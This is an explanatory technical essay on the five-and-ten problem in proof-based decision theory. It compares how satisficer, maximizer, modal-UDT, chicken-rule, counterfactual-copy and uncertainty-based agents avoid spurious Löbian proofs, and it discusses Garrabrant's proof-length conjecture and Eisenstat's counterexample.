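2. If the program cooperates, it gets 2, and the claim about defecting is vacuously true. So P is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, S proves P.

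The program therefore cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and gets 2 instead of 3. S also proves that defecting yields 3, but this doesn't make S inconsistent, because the two figures for defecting imply only that the program does not defect.

### Maximizers that keep the first figure

A maximizer proves a payoff for each bill and takes the bill with the higher one. It has no fallback action. Whether it is exposed depends on when it stops searching for proofs.

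An agent is exposed if its rule is to stop searching as soon as it has proved one payoff for each bill, because it may record 0 for the $10 and never look for the correct payoff. Whether it does so depends on the order in which it searches for proofs.

Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent that follows this rule with an oracle can record only two figures for any bill: its true payoff and the first figure on its list. Suppose the list for the $10 is 0, 5, 10, and the agent records 5:

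1. S proves "if A = 10 then U = 5", and it also proves "if A = 10 then U = 10" from the universe's code.
2. U is a single number, so S proves that A is not 10.
3. S then proves "if A = 10 then U = 0" vacuously.
4. The agent tries 0 before 5, so it would have recorded 0.

A middle figure is therefore impossible, and only the top of each list can do any harm.

This suggests the remedy of putting a million, or any other figure above every real payoff, at the top of both lists. If S proved that the agent rejects one of the bills, the agent would record a million for that bill. It would then take a bill recorded at a million and receive at most 10, so S would have proved a falsehood. A sound S therefore never proves that the agent rejects either bill, so the agent records 5 and 10 and takes the $10.

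Benson-Tilsen concludes that starting with the highest figure is the only order that guarantees the best payoff in every universe. Suppose the list for the first bill starts with 5, the list for the second starts with a million, and the second bill pays 6. If S proves that the agent rejects the first bill, the agent records 5 for the first and at least 6 for the second, so it does reject the first. By Löb's theorem, S proves the rejection, and the agent leaves the first bill even if it pays 1,000. Benson-Tilsen's proof assumes that a higher payoff is always possible. If the only possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent takes the $10 in a tie, the list for the $10 can safely start with 5 as well.

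### Maximizers that collect every figure

Suppose instead that the maximizer collects every figure that S proves for each bill, with no limit on the length of the proofs, and takes the bill with the highest figure. It considers a finite range of figures that includes 5, 10 and a million. A reply under *What a reduction of "could" could look like* spells out why such an agent makes the right choice in Newcomb's problem. Applied to the two bills, the argument runs as follows:

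1. Call the bill that the agent takes x and the other bill y. The highest figure for x is at least as high as the highest figure for y.
2. "A = x" is true, so every figure the agent collects for x is the true payoff. There is only one such figure, and it is 5 or 10.
3. Suppose the agent collects two different figures for y. Since U is a single number, S proves that A is not y.
4. S then proves vacuously that taking y yields a million, and the agent collects this figure too.
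5. A million is more than the figure for x, which contradicts line 1.
6. So the agent collects exactly one figure for each bill. The natural proofs give 5 for the $5 and 10 for the $10, and the agent takes the $10.

The low estimate "if A = 10 then U = 0" can't appear, because it would be a second estimate for the $10. Anything that makes a low estimate vacuously provable also makes a huge estimate provable, and this agent acts on huge estimates. As in the heavy ghost argument, S can't prove which bill this agent takes. Slepnev relied on this in the same discussion, when a participant tried to use Löb's theorem to show that two such agents would cooperate. He replied that a proof of the agent's choice would also have to rule out any other proof of a higher payoff. The derivation of the spurious proof fails for the same reason, because it needs a step from "P has a proof" to "the agent takes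 the $5". The same obstacle prevents the self-fulfilling cooperation that FairBot achieves.

### Where a length limit matters

A real search has to stop at some proof length k, which leaves the argument with two weak points. One is that the agent may find two figures for the bill it rejects but be unable to combine their proofs into a proof of a million within that length. This does no harm with the two bills, because if the agent has found the natural proof for the $10, it has a figure of 10 for that bill, and a low second figure for the $5 changes nothing.

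The limit does matter if it excludes every proof that the $10 yields 10. In the universe where the program runs a long computation before paying 10, suppose the shortest such proof is 1,000,300 symbols long, an invented figure. With a limit of 20,000 symbols, the agent proves that the $5 yields 5. The only figure it could act on for the $10 is the true one, and the proof of that is longer than the limit, so it takes the $5.

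The agent may take the $5 without any spurious proof, because it has not proved what it would get by taking the $10. Raising the proof-length limit to two million symbols lets it find the natural proof, and it then takes the $10.

### Why Fallenstein and Slepnev disagree

Fallenstein calls Slepnev's system vulnerable, although Slepnev had argued that it works, because the two describe agents with different stopping rules. Slepnev's 2010 agent collects figures up to its limit, while Fallenstein's compares a single figure for each action. Benson-Tilsen's summary of Slepnev's model also describes the single-figure version.

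Fallenstein argues that it is "not obviously inconsistent" for the agent to prove that the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 1, and then take the $5. That is correct for an agent that keeps one figure for each bill. If the agent also collected the natural figure of 10 for the $10, it would take the $10, and the theorem that the $10 yields 1 would be false. This situation therefore can't arise for Slepnev's original agent, provided S is sound and the natural proof is within the limit.

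Fallenstein's note cites *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* to support its claim, but the agent in that post acts on a single supplied proof and doesn't collect figures either. A designer checking an agent against the note therefore needs to find out whether the agent keeps searching after it has one figure for each bill.

### Trying the highest payoff first

A satisficer is safe but needs a suitable threshold. One way to supply the threshold is to start at the highest possible payoff and work down. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, present a rule of this kind, which they call proof-based UDT. It is also known as modal UDT, after the modal logic of provability. For the two bills:

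```
A():
    for each payoff u in 10, 5, 0:
        for each bill a in 5, 10:
            if S proves "A = a → U = u":  return a
    return 5
```

This version considers the $5 before the $10 at each payoff and has the $5 as its fallback, so nothing in the code favours the $10. It still takes the $10:

1. The agent checks whether S proves "if A = 5 then U = 10". If S did, the agent would return 5 and get 5, and the sentence would be false. A sound S therefore has no such proof.
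2. The agent checks whether S proves "if A = 10 then U = 10". S does, from the universe's code, so the agent returns 10.

The agent never checks whether the $10 yields 0, so a low estimate can't influence it. Only an overestimate of the $5 could make it take the $5, and taking it would refute the estimate. With an oracle, this rule acts on the highest payoff that S proves for any bill. The maximizer that collects every payoff does the same, but this rule stops at the first one it finds provable. It also has much the same effect as the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any action it proves it won't take.

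According to the argument in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, either this agent gets the best outcome on its list, or S never proves that it rejects an action. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) concludes that S never proves that the agent rejects a particular action, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the agent considers the $10 before the $5 at each payoff. Its first check then succeeds, and S can verify this, so S proves that A is 10 and not 5. This does no harm, because the agent has already found the best bill.

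The main practical difficulty is knowing when no proof exists. In the program above, the agent has to establish that "if A = 5 then U = 10" has no proof before it can consider the $10. It can't do this by searching through all texts, because the search would never end. Soares and Fallenstein therefore assume a halting oracle, which no real program can have. They argue that this is acceptable because the rule is meant to define the best choice, not to be a practical algorithm.

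A length limit for each check would let the program run. The agent still couldn't take the $5 on the false claim that it yields 10, and it would take the $10 if the natural proof that the $10 yields 10 fitted within the limit. If that proof didn't fit, the agent would move on to a payoff of 5 and take the $5, as the collecting maximizer does. Checking all the sentences at once and acting on the first proof would not be a good substitute, because the agent might prove that the $5 yields 5 before it proved that the $10 yields 10.

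Even with an oracle, the rule finds the best action only if S can prove its payoff. Suppose the $10 pays 10 if a certain sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the sentence is true but S can't prove it. The agent then can't prove that the $10 yields 10, so it takes the $5, which provably yields 5. Soares and Fallenstein expect this kind of difficulty when S is too weak, which may well happen if the environment contains other agents searching for proofs about what the agent will do. The rule also has trouble with environments that involve chance, where there may be no proof of a definite outcome.

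The protection against spurious proofs also depends on the agent applying the rule to its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein show that it can fail when the rule is used to judge another program's options. Suppose the other program always takes the $10, and the judge considers the $5 first. S proves that the program doesn't take the $5, so it proves vacuously that taking the $5 yields 10. Following the rule, the judge concludes that the $5 is the program's best option. An agent applying the rule to itself would then take the $5, which would make the theorem false. Here the theorem stays true because the program takes the $10 whatever the judge concludes.

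For an agent's own choices, *Troll Bridge* describes taking the action with the highest provable utility as a way to eliminate spurious counterfactuals in problems like the five-and-ten. Its author, Demski, prefers to call this rule "proof-based decision theory" because updatelessness isn't central to it. But Demski says the rule fails on the Troll Bridge problem, in which an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely, but a troll destroys the bridge under it if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

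### The rules compared

In the simple universe, with a sound S and a limit long enough to include the natural proofs, the rules give these results:

| Rule | What the agent must prove before it acts | Can a spurious proof make it take the $5? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer, threshold 7 | the bill it takes yields at least 7 | no | takes the $10 |
| Satisficer, threshold 4 | the bill it takes yields at least 4 | no, but a natural proof can | takes whichever bill it first proves good enough |
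| Meliorizer, fallback $10 | the $5 yields more than the $10 | yes | takes the $5 if the search is long enough |
| Meliorizer, fallback $5 | the $10 yields more than the $5 | no | takes the $10 |
| Maximizer, first figure for each bill | one figure for each bill | yes | depends on the order of the search |
| Maximizer, every figure | every figure it can for each bill | no | takes the $10 |
| Highest payoff first | the bill it takes yields the highest payoff not yet ruled out | no | takes the $10 |

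## Repairs that change what the agent knows or can prove

To keep the rule of Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is worth more, a designer has to block the spurious proof some other way. Its derivation relies on two facts about the agent. A proof of P makes the agent take the $5 (□P → A = 5, the first line), and taking the $5 makes P true (A = 5 → P, the fourth line). If either is missing, the derivation can't establish □P → P, which Löb's theorem requires. Each known way of removing one of these facts also removes something the agent could have used.

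### Hiding the source code

S proves the first line from the agent's code, so the most direct repair is to withhold that code. Let A be a bare symbol in S, with no axiom about it except that A is 5 or 10, and let S keep the universe program. The agent searches for the same nine sentences as before:

1. S still proves A = 5 → P, from the universe's code and logic.
2. S can't prove □P → A = 5, because none of its axioms connects A with a search for proofs.
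3. The axioms hold equally well if A stands for 10. In that case U is 10 and P is false, so S doesn't prove P.
4. The other two sentences with x > y are contradictions. If S is consistent, the search fails and the agent takes the $10.

A commenter under *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* describes hiding the agent's source code from it as "reintroducing a cartesian barrier" between the decision process and everything else. The agent is then like Alexei, who plays a game that doesn't contain him. *Spurious Counterfactuals* describes the goal as building agents that avoid the error "despite having full access to their own source code", so hiding the code gives up on that goal.

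Withholding an agent's code from it has a drawback when another program in the universe computes the same choice. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) calls this link *subjunctive dependence*, a term from a MIRI paper on decision theory. It holds between two decision processes that involve the same calculation, even if neither causes the other. In Newcomb's problem, for example, it connects the player's choice with the prediction. An agent needs access to its own code to discover such a link by comparing programs.

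Suppose again that the agent has a twin with the same source code, and that a checker pays both of them nothing if they choose differently. Let B be the twin's choice. If S has the code of both programs, it proves A = B, and therefore that taking the $10 yields 10. If the designer hides only the agent's code, S can't prove A = B, and the spurious proof returns by way of the twin:

1. **□P → B = 5.** This comes from the twin's code, which S can still read.
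2. **B = 5 → P.** If the twin takes the $5, the agent gets 5 for taking the $5 and nothing for taking the $10.
3. **□P → P.** This chains the two lines above.
4. **P.** This follows by Löb's theorem.

The agent and its twin each find a proof of P and take the $5. The low estimate for the $10 isn't vacuous here, because an agent that took the $10 while its twin took the $5 would get nothing. But two programs with the same code can't choose differently, and S no longer contains the information needed to prove that.

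Hiding the twin's code as well would block this proof. The agent would then take the $10 as its fallback, without being able to prove what either bill pays. The designer would also have to find every program in the universe that computes the agent's choice. In the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011), one participant considered replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S can't analyze, but lost interest because anyone who can find all the agent's instances in the world has "already solved the problem".

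### Hickman's counterfactual agents

Another approach leaves the code in view and changes the sentences that the agent tries to prove. In *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, Joshua Hickman makes the chooser an input to the universe program. He also defines an operation, CounterfactuallyDoing, that takes an agent, a situation and a choice. It returns a new agent that makes this choice in this situation and otherwise behaves like the original. Simplified, the programs are:

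```
A(self):
    A5  = a copy of self that returns 5 in this situation
    A10 = a copy of self that returns 10 in this situation
    spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "U(A5) = x and U(A10) = y"    with x and y in {0, 5, 10}
    if the search finds a proof with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                               return 10

U(actor):
    if actor returns 10:  return 10
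    if actor returns 5:   return 5
```

The copy A5 returns 5 without searching, so S has a short proof that U(A5) = 5, and likewise one that U(A10) = 10. These two facts refute every sentence with x > y. If S is consistent, the search fails and the agent takes the $10.

This repair, unlike hiding the code, leaves the first line of the derivation intact. Let P′ be the sentence "U(A5) = 5 and U(A10) = 0". A proof of P′ would still make the agent take the $5. The fourth line fails, because taking the $5 doesn't make P′ true. The original P contained an implication about the agent's own action, which was vacuously true if the agent did something else. P′ instead contains two equations about programs whose choices are fixed, and U(A10) = 0 is false whatever the agent does.

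Hickman also wants to block the optimizer's inference, in which an agent concludes that an action must be good because it would only choose good actions. His example is a professor who imagines slashing his own car's tyres. If the professor assumes he is sensible, he may infer that he would have had an excellent reason, such as needing an excuse to miss an appointment. The copy that slashes the tyres doesn't do so for a reason, so its action isn't evidence that slashing them was wise.

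According to Hickman, the operation also handles longer decisions. In one of his examples, an agent picks a number twice and wins the corresponding prize if the picks match. To evaluate its first pick, the agent has to work out what a copy of itself with that pick already fixed will pick second. If the first pick is 5, the copy can prove that a second 5 pays more than a second 10, so it picks 5. If the first pick is 10, the copy picks 10 only because its search fails. If proofs are limited to k symbols, a proof that the search fails may be too long, so the agent might not find out what a first pick of 10 is worth. It would then pick 10 as its fallback and win the larger prize anyway. But if matching 5s paid 10 and matching 10s paid 5, the same agent could win the smaller prize. Hickman notes that he had not put his proposal into a theorem prover.

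#### Is it a causal intervention?

A commenter under Hickman's post agreed that the proposal works for the two bills but called it "basically CDT" (causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its effects). The commenter compared CounterfactuallyDoing to Pearl's operation of setting a variable by hand, and doubted that it would work on the harder problems that people had designed proof-based UDT to solve. One is the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver can't tell two motorway exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

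Hickman replied that one could use these counterfactuals with any decision theory. He wanted a formalism in which an agent that proves things about itself could solve even very simple decisions, and choosing between the two bills was perhaps the easiest decision he could imagine. He thought that if the model seemed to imply a particular decision theory, that was because it was too simple to express some of the others. He had an extension in mind that he suspected could express UDT.

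Newcomb's problem suggests that both are partly right. Suppose the universe program uses its input twice, once to compute the prediction and once to compute the choice. Substituting a copy that takes only the opaque box changes both the prediction and the choice, so the agent correctly values that action at a million dollars. Causal decision theory would hold the prediction fixed and recommend taking both boxes. But if the predictor runs its own version of the agent, written into the universe program, the substitution doesn't change that version, and the commenter's description is accurate.

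Hickman's agent takes the $5 when the twin is written into the universe program. If the agent takes the $5, so does the twin, and a copy that takes the $10 would get nothing because of the checker. So A = 5 implies P′, which restores the fourth line. The first line held all along, so by Löb's theorem S proves P′.

Benson-Tilsen considered a similar substitution in 2014. If the payoff depends only on the action chosen, an agent could search for proofs about the payoff of each possible policy, and its evaluations would be correct. Benson-Tilsen kept the harder formulation because the purpose was to understand agents that can use deduction to "recognize other copies of themselves".

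In an update to his post, Hickman describes a drawback of his solution when players can read each other's code. Suppose his agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that cooperates only if doing so makes the other player cooperate. The agent considers two copies of itself, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Neither copy responds to what the opponent does, so the opponent defects against both. The agent concludes that it will face defection either way, and defects. Hickman says his solution relies on treating an agent that reliably makes a choice the same as one that has committed to it in advance, but this opponent treats them differently.

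### A copy with a decision counter

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* makes a similar proposal but identifies the decision by a number. The agent keeps a count of its decisions. When it reaches decision n, it considers one copy of itself for each possible action. Each copy starts from the agent's initial state and behaves exactly as the agent does, except that at decision n it immediately takes its assigned action. If the agent can prove that one of these copies has the highest expected utility, it takes that copy's action.

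With the two bills, one copy takes the $5 and gets 5, and the other takes the $10 and gets 10. The agent can prove both payoffs, so it takes the $10. As in Hickman's version, the agent's own choice doesn't affect whether the statements about payoffs are true, so the fourth line of the derivation fails. The deliberating agent isn't one of the copies. A commenter thought this was a useful difference from a related method they had suggested, which erases information about the agent until several agents fit the description.

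Another commenter asked how the agent could calculate the utility of a different agent in its position if the environment contains the original agent in some complicated way. For the universe program with two lines, we know where to put the copy. The commenter pointed out that if the agent could always separate itself from its environment like this, the five-and-ten problem wouldn't arise, just as it doesn't for AIXI.

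### The chicken rule

The chicken rule changes what S can prove by making the agent contradict any proof that it will reject an action. Slepnev's 2011 post states it as the first step of the agent's program, and Nesov says in the discussion that he had worked it out earlier that year as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Added to Demski and Garrabrant's agent, it gives:

```
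A():
    if S proves "A ≠ 10":  return 10
    if S proves "A ≠ 5":   return 5
    if S proves one of the nine sentences, with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:  return 10
```

As in Slepnev's version, the agent uses an oracle to find out what S proves. The new lines of code reverse the first line of the derivation:

1. Suppose S proves P. Then it proves "if A = 10 then U = 0".
2. S also proves "if A = 10 then U = 10", from the universe's code. U is a single number, so S proves A ≠ 10.
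3. The agent's first check succeeds, and it returns 10.
4. S has therefore proved a falsehood.

So a sound S doesn't prove P. It doesn't prove A ≠ 10 or A ≠ 5 either, since the agent would make either theorem false. All the checks fail, so the agent takes the $10 as its fallback. Slepnev used the same argument to show that his agent can't prove a false payoff for either action in Newcomb's problem.

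*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that a spurious proof might avoid any statement about the agent's choice. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and a brain scan shows that it will picture only 5. Choosing 10 would require picturing 10, which contradicts the scan, so one can derive any payoff for taking the $10. According to the post, the rule doesn't prevent this, because the proof uses what the agent pictures without first establishing which bill it takes.

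But the rule applies to everything that S can prove, whatever the order of the steps. If S proves that the agent doesn't picture 10, and that choosing 10 requires picturing 10, then it also proves A ≠ 10. The agent would then take the $10, so a sound S can't prove both premises. The objection would hold for an agent that searched only for proofs up to some length, if the extra step made the proof too long.

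*A model of UDT without proof limits* leaves that room without using an oracle, in a universe that pays 5 for one action and 10 for any other. The agent first proves a payoff for each action. If the longest of these proofs has length L, it then looks for proofs that it won't take some action, up to a much greater length such as 10 to the power L. If the agent had proved a low payoff for taking the $10, that proof and the short, direct proof that taking it pays 10 would combine into a proof of A ≠ 10 well within the second limit. *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* later reached the same rule through Rosser's work on provability, in a version which guarantees that any proof that the agent rejects an action is longer than the shortest proof of that action's payoff.

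The drawback is that the agent gives up knowledge of its own choice. We can work out that the agent with the oracle takes the $10, but S can't prove it. If S proved A = 10, it would also prove A ≠ 5, and the agent would then take the $5. Benson-Tilsen writes that the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge".

### Adding uncertainty

A common suggestion is that a real agent would never be certain of its own action. It might know its source code perfectly and still be unsure about the hardware that runs it. This matters most for agents that use probabilities. Such an agent evaluates the $10 by the probability of each payoff given that it takes the $10:

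> P(U = 10 | A = 10) = P(U = 10 and A = 10) / P(A = 10)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, both probabilities on the right are 0, and 0/0 is undefined. Even slight uncertainty about the action makes the fraction well defined.

Demski and Garrabrant reply that uncertainty about the situation often does not block the spurious proof. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the usual problem within that 95%. Suppose it assigns the other 5% to the possibility that both bills are counterfeit and worth nothing. If it proves P about the universe with genuine bills, it values the $5 at 0.95 × $5 = $4.75 and the $10 at $0. It therefore takes the $5, which makes P true, and every line of the derivation still holds. To change the choice, the $10 bill would have to be worth over $95 more than the $5 bill in the 5% case.

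Uncertainty about the action affects the third line of the derivation, which uses the fact that anything follows from "A = 10" when A is 5. A conditional probability isn't vacuous in this way if A = 10 has some chance of happening. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a well-defined answer can still be unreasonable. In their example, an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It could go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. It therefore expects going right to turn out badly, and goes left.

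The same thing can happen with the two bills. Suppose an agent is almost certain that it will take the $5. It believes that only a cosmic ray could make it take the $10, and that the damage would lead it to lose $20 soon afterwards. It therefore expects to end up $10 worse off if it takes the $10. Making the cosmic ray rarer doesn't help, because its probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the conditional expectation and cancels out. An undamaged agent that took the $10 would have $10, but this agent gives that case no probability. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that if the agent takes the $5 because of this low estimate, its reasoning has gone wrong.

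A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post proposed a more carefully chosen kind of uncertainty, to help with proofs rather than to change the agent's behaviour. The reader suggested imagining that each agent has a small probability p of being a different program that acts at random, and calculating what happens as p approaches 0. This works when the only choice is between the two bills. The random program sometimes takes the $10 and gets 10 whenever it does, so the agent values the $10 correctly.

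Slepnev objected that in Newcomb's problem the method requires the agent and the predictor's copy of it to change together, which he considered too strong an assumption. The assumption also matters in the case with the twin. Suppose p is 1% and both programs take the $5 unless replaced, with separate chances of replacement. If the agent takes the $10, its twin still takes the $5 with 99.5% probability, in which case the checker pays nothing. The agent then values the $10 at 5 cents and the $5 at nearly $5. If the random program replaced both at once and made the same choice for both, the agent would value the $10 at $10.

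An agent can also force itself to try each action with a small probability. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this method, epsilon-exploration, as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that use probabilities, and reports that an agent using it learns to take the $10 nearly every time. Demski and Garrabrant give a counterexample in which an agent applies to be a security guard. The applicant might get away with one random, unpredictable theft, but an interviewer who can read its source code wouldn't hire an applicant that steals as a normal action.

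## What the case shows about material implication

The safe decision rules keep the "if" of ordinary logic and restrict which proofs the agent acts on. A more basic complaint is that this "if" is the wrong tool for comparing actions. An agent takes only one action, so for any other action, the sentence "if I take it, the payoff is u" is vacuously true for every value of u.

If the agent takes the $5, the true implications about its payoffs assign only the figure 5 to the $5, but every figure to the $10, including 0, 10 and a million. The same implications would be true if the universe paid a million for the $10, or nothing. They therefore carry no information about what the $10 is worth, and an agent that relied only on their truth could not compare the two options.

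### Fallenstein's example

Fallenstein worked out a case of this in 2010, in the discussion under *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The agent in the example doesn't search for proofs. It has a function that gives a probability to each sentence of the form "if A = a then U = u". It uses these probabilities to calculate the expected payoff of each action, then takes the action with the highest. The universe pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2:

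```
U():
    if A() = 1:  return 1000
    otherwise:   return 5
```

The designer needs some way to tell a good probability function from a bad one. Fallenstein had once thought it might work to score each function by how much probability it gives to false sentences. The example shows that this isn't enough. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that each function is certain of its estimates:

| Function | Estimate for action 1 | Estimate for action 2 | Action taken | Payoff | False estimates |
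|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | none |
| bad | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | none |

With the bad function, the agent takes action 2 and gets 5, so "if A = 2 then U = 5" is true and "if A = 1 then U = 1" is vacuously true. Both functions get a perfect score because the agent's action depends on the function and determines which sentences are true.

Fallenstein's version gives the two misleading sentences a probability of 99% each. If the function put the remaining 1% on "if A = 1 then U = 1,000", that alone would add 10 to the expected payoff of action 1, and the agent would take action 1. To mislead the agent, the function has to put the 1% on a smaller payoff.

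### Truth and provability

Slepnev replied that a source of estimates can therefore be "100% truthful and evil", since a statement can be true without a proof. He added that this distinction seemed to be "the heart of decision theory". His own agent acts only on implications it has proved. "If A = 1 then U = 1" may be true because the agent takes action 2, but the agent may still have no proof of it.

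With the two bills, we can say exactly how much protection this gives. S always proves the natural figure of 10 for the $10, and a proof of any other figure would also show that the agent rejects the $10. So there are only two possibilities:

- S doesn't prove that the agent rejects the $10. Then a consistent S proves one figure for the $10, the correct one.
- S proves that the agent rejects the $10. Then it proves every figure for the $10, vacuously.

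In the second case, every true implication about the $10 is also provable, so requiring a proof excludes none of them. The spurious proof creates this case. A proof of P would make Demski and Garrabrant's agent take the $5, which would make P true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and so is the fact that the agent rejects the $10.

If a program halts, S proves which bill it rejects, and therefore proves every material implication of the form "if the program takes that bill, it gets u dollars", whatever the value of u. Slepnev's 2010 agent is safe only because those proofs are too long for it to find before it chooses.

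Slepnev's later wording allows for this. In the discussion under *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* (2018), he wrote that counterfactuals are "about what the agent will prove, not what's true". He pictured the theorems that the agent proves before deciding as a finite tree inside the infinite tree of everything its axioms imply. The agent can change the finite tree's shape by exploring some directions further, which explains why the length and order of the search matter so much. But this also makes the payoff of taking the $10 depend partly on the agent's search, when it should depend on the bill.

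### What a conditional would have to do

These failures suggest three requirements for a conditional "if the agent takes a, the payoff is u" that an agent could use to choose:

1. It gives each action exactly one payoff.
2. The payoff it gives an action doesn't depend on which action the agent takes.
3. For the action the agent does take, it gives the payoff the agent receives.

In a universe whose payoff depends only on the bill taken, these three requirements fully determine the conditional. Some program takes the $10 and gets 10. The third requirement means that the conditional must give 10 for the $10 when applied to that program, and the second means that it must also do so when applied to a program that takes the $5. The same reasoning gives 5 for the $5. The conditional therefore recovers the function f(5) = 5 and f(10) = 10, which Alexei has from the start and Emmy lacks.

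The second requirement has to be stated more carefully if the universe contains a twin or a predictor, because it may then be correct to assign different payoffs to two programs that take the same action. This difficulty doesn't affect the tests below.

Material implication meets only the third requirement. If A is 5 and "if A = 5 then U = u" is true, then U is u. For the bill the agent rejects, the conditional is true for every value of u, and which bill that is depends on what the agent does.

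Provable implication does better on the first requirement, but it can fail to give an answer in two ways. Fallenstein names both in *Third-person counterfactuals*, a forum post about judging what an agent would have got by acting differently. The post proposes that action a *leads to* payoff u if S proves "if A = a then U = u" and doesn't prove that the agent rejects a. If S does prove that the agent rejects a, there are "not enough counterfactuals". If S doesn't prove any payoff for a, the counterfactuals are "ambiguous".

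For Demski and Garrabrant's agent, the definition gives 5 for the $5 and no answer for the $10. That is better than giving 0, but it leaves nothing to compare the 5 with. For the agent that tries the highest payoff first, and considers the $5 before the $10, the definition gives 5 and 10, because S can't prove that this agent rejects either bill. Fallenstein shows that whenever every action has an answer, this agent's rule takes the action with the best answer. The rule works down from the highest payoff, so it can't stop before it reaches the best answer, and must stop there.

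The second requirement is still not met. S proves "if A = 10 then U = 0" about Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which takes the $5. If S is sound, it can't prove the same sentence about the mirror-image agent, which takes the $10, even though the universe program is the same. Fallenstein's definition rules out using the theorem about the first agent, but the post warns that in other universes the definition gives a definite answer that seems wrong.

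### The proof-length conjecture

Garrabrant's conjecture, the "trolljecture" from the MIRI workshop, uses the length of proofs as well as their existence. Suppose S has a proof of "if X then Y" that is much shorter than any proof of "if X then not Y". According to the conjecture, Y would have happened if X had been the case. The conjecture was deliberately informal, and "much shorter" had no fixed meaning.

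The conjecture gives the right answer for the simple universe. "If A = 10 then U = 10" has a natural proof that takes a few lines, while the proof of "if A = 10 then U = 0" needs Löb's theorem. With the invented lengths used earlier, 300 symbols for the first proof and 10,000 for the second, the conjecture gives 10 even though both sentences are theorems.

Making the $10 branch harder to compute doesn't refute the conjecture either. The natural proof might then be longer than the spurious one. But the spurious proof establishes A = 5 before it reaches P, and a few more lines turn A = 5 into a vacuous proof of "if A = 10 then U = 10". The two opposing sentences then have proofs of about the same length, so the conjecture doesn't distinguish between them. To refute it, someone had to find a case in which S proves a bad payoff for an action without first proving that the agent rejects it.

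Sam Eisenstat found one, and *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* presents it in full. With the actions renamed to match the two bills, and with Peano arithmetic as S, the programs are:

```
U():
    if A() = 10:
        if S is consistent:  return 10
        otherwise:           return 0
    otherwise:               return 5

A():
    if S proves "A = 10 → U = 10":  return 10
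    otherwise:                      return 5
```

Both programs are idealised, because no real program can check whether S is consistent or whether a sentence has no proof. The agent resembles the one that tries the highest payoff first. It takes the $10 if it can prove that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes the $5, which certainly yields 5.

S proves that taking the $10 yields nothing. A slightly shortened version of the argument is:

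1. Suppose A = 10. By the agent's code, S proves "if A = 10 then U = 10".
2. S can verify that this proof exists, and therefore that the agent takes the $10. So S proves A = 10.
3. Combining these, S proves U = 10.
4. The universe returns 10 only if S is consistent. So S proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S is inconsistent.
6. The universe therefore returns 0.

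S can carry out all of this reasoning, so it proves "if A = 10 then U = 0". It doesn't prove "if A = 10 then U = 10", because the agent would then take the $10, and S would prove both that U is 10 and that U is 0. The agent's search therefore fails, and it takes the $5. S also doesn't prove that the agent rejects the $10, since "if A = 10 then U = 10" would then follow vacuously.

One implication has a proof and the opposing one has none, so the conjecture gives a payoff of 0 for the $10. By the same reasoning, it implies that if the agent had taken the $10, arithmetic would have been inconsistent. Both results seem wrong. A program that simply returned 10 would get 10 in this universe. Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone assumes, and which bill a program returns has no effect on that.

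The example is also the kind of case Fallenstein warned about. S proves one payoff for each bill and doesn't prove that the agent rejects either. By the definition in *Third-person counterfactuals*, taking the $5 leads to 5 and taking the $10 leads to 0, so the agent seems to have chosen correctly.

The trouble starts in the first step, which reasons from the agent's action back to the search that caused it. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* compares this with Pearl's method of cutting the arrows that lead into a variable before changing it. Someone who asks what would happen if the agent took the $10 isn't asking what would have to be true for it to do so. Ordinary logic allows inference in both directions, and the post concludes that nobody yet has a good equivalent of Pearl's method for logical facts.

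The example also works if the agent searches only proofs of up to n symbols. The length of the proof that taking the $10 yields nothing grows only logarithmically with n, while any proof that taking it yields 10 must be longer than n.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea by changing the premises. It assumes everything one wants to hold fixed, even if the assumptions contradict each other. Here, the assumptions are that S is consistent and that A = 10. Deriving U = 10 from them takes only two lines of the universe program, whereas deriving U = 0 requires a proof of Gödel's theorem, so the shorter proof now gives the answer that seems right.

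The revised method measures how far one can reason from false premises before reaching a contradiction. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is very long, so a mathematician could say a good deal about what would follow if the theorem were false. Premises with a short refutation support much weaker conclusions. The revised conjecture was meant for an outside observer judging an agent's options, and it did not cover an agent that used the method to choose. Eisenstat found another counterexample, which refuted the revised conjecture.

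Proof lengths also make poor substitutes for probabilities. *Counterfactual Induction* tries to build them into logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. The resulting values need not behave like probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events will happen, and consider the four statements of the form "one of these three events will happen". Whichever event occurs, three of the statements are true, so their probabilities must add up to 3. Values based on proof length can give each statement about ½, for a total of 2. An agent couldn't safely use such values in the usual formula for expected payoff.

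| Meaning of "if" | One payoff for each action | Same payoff whichever action the agent takes | Correct for the action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| the implication is true | no, the rejected action has every payoff | no | yes |
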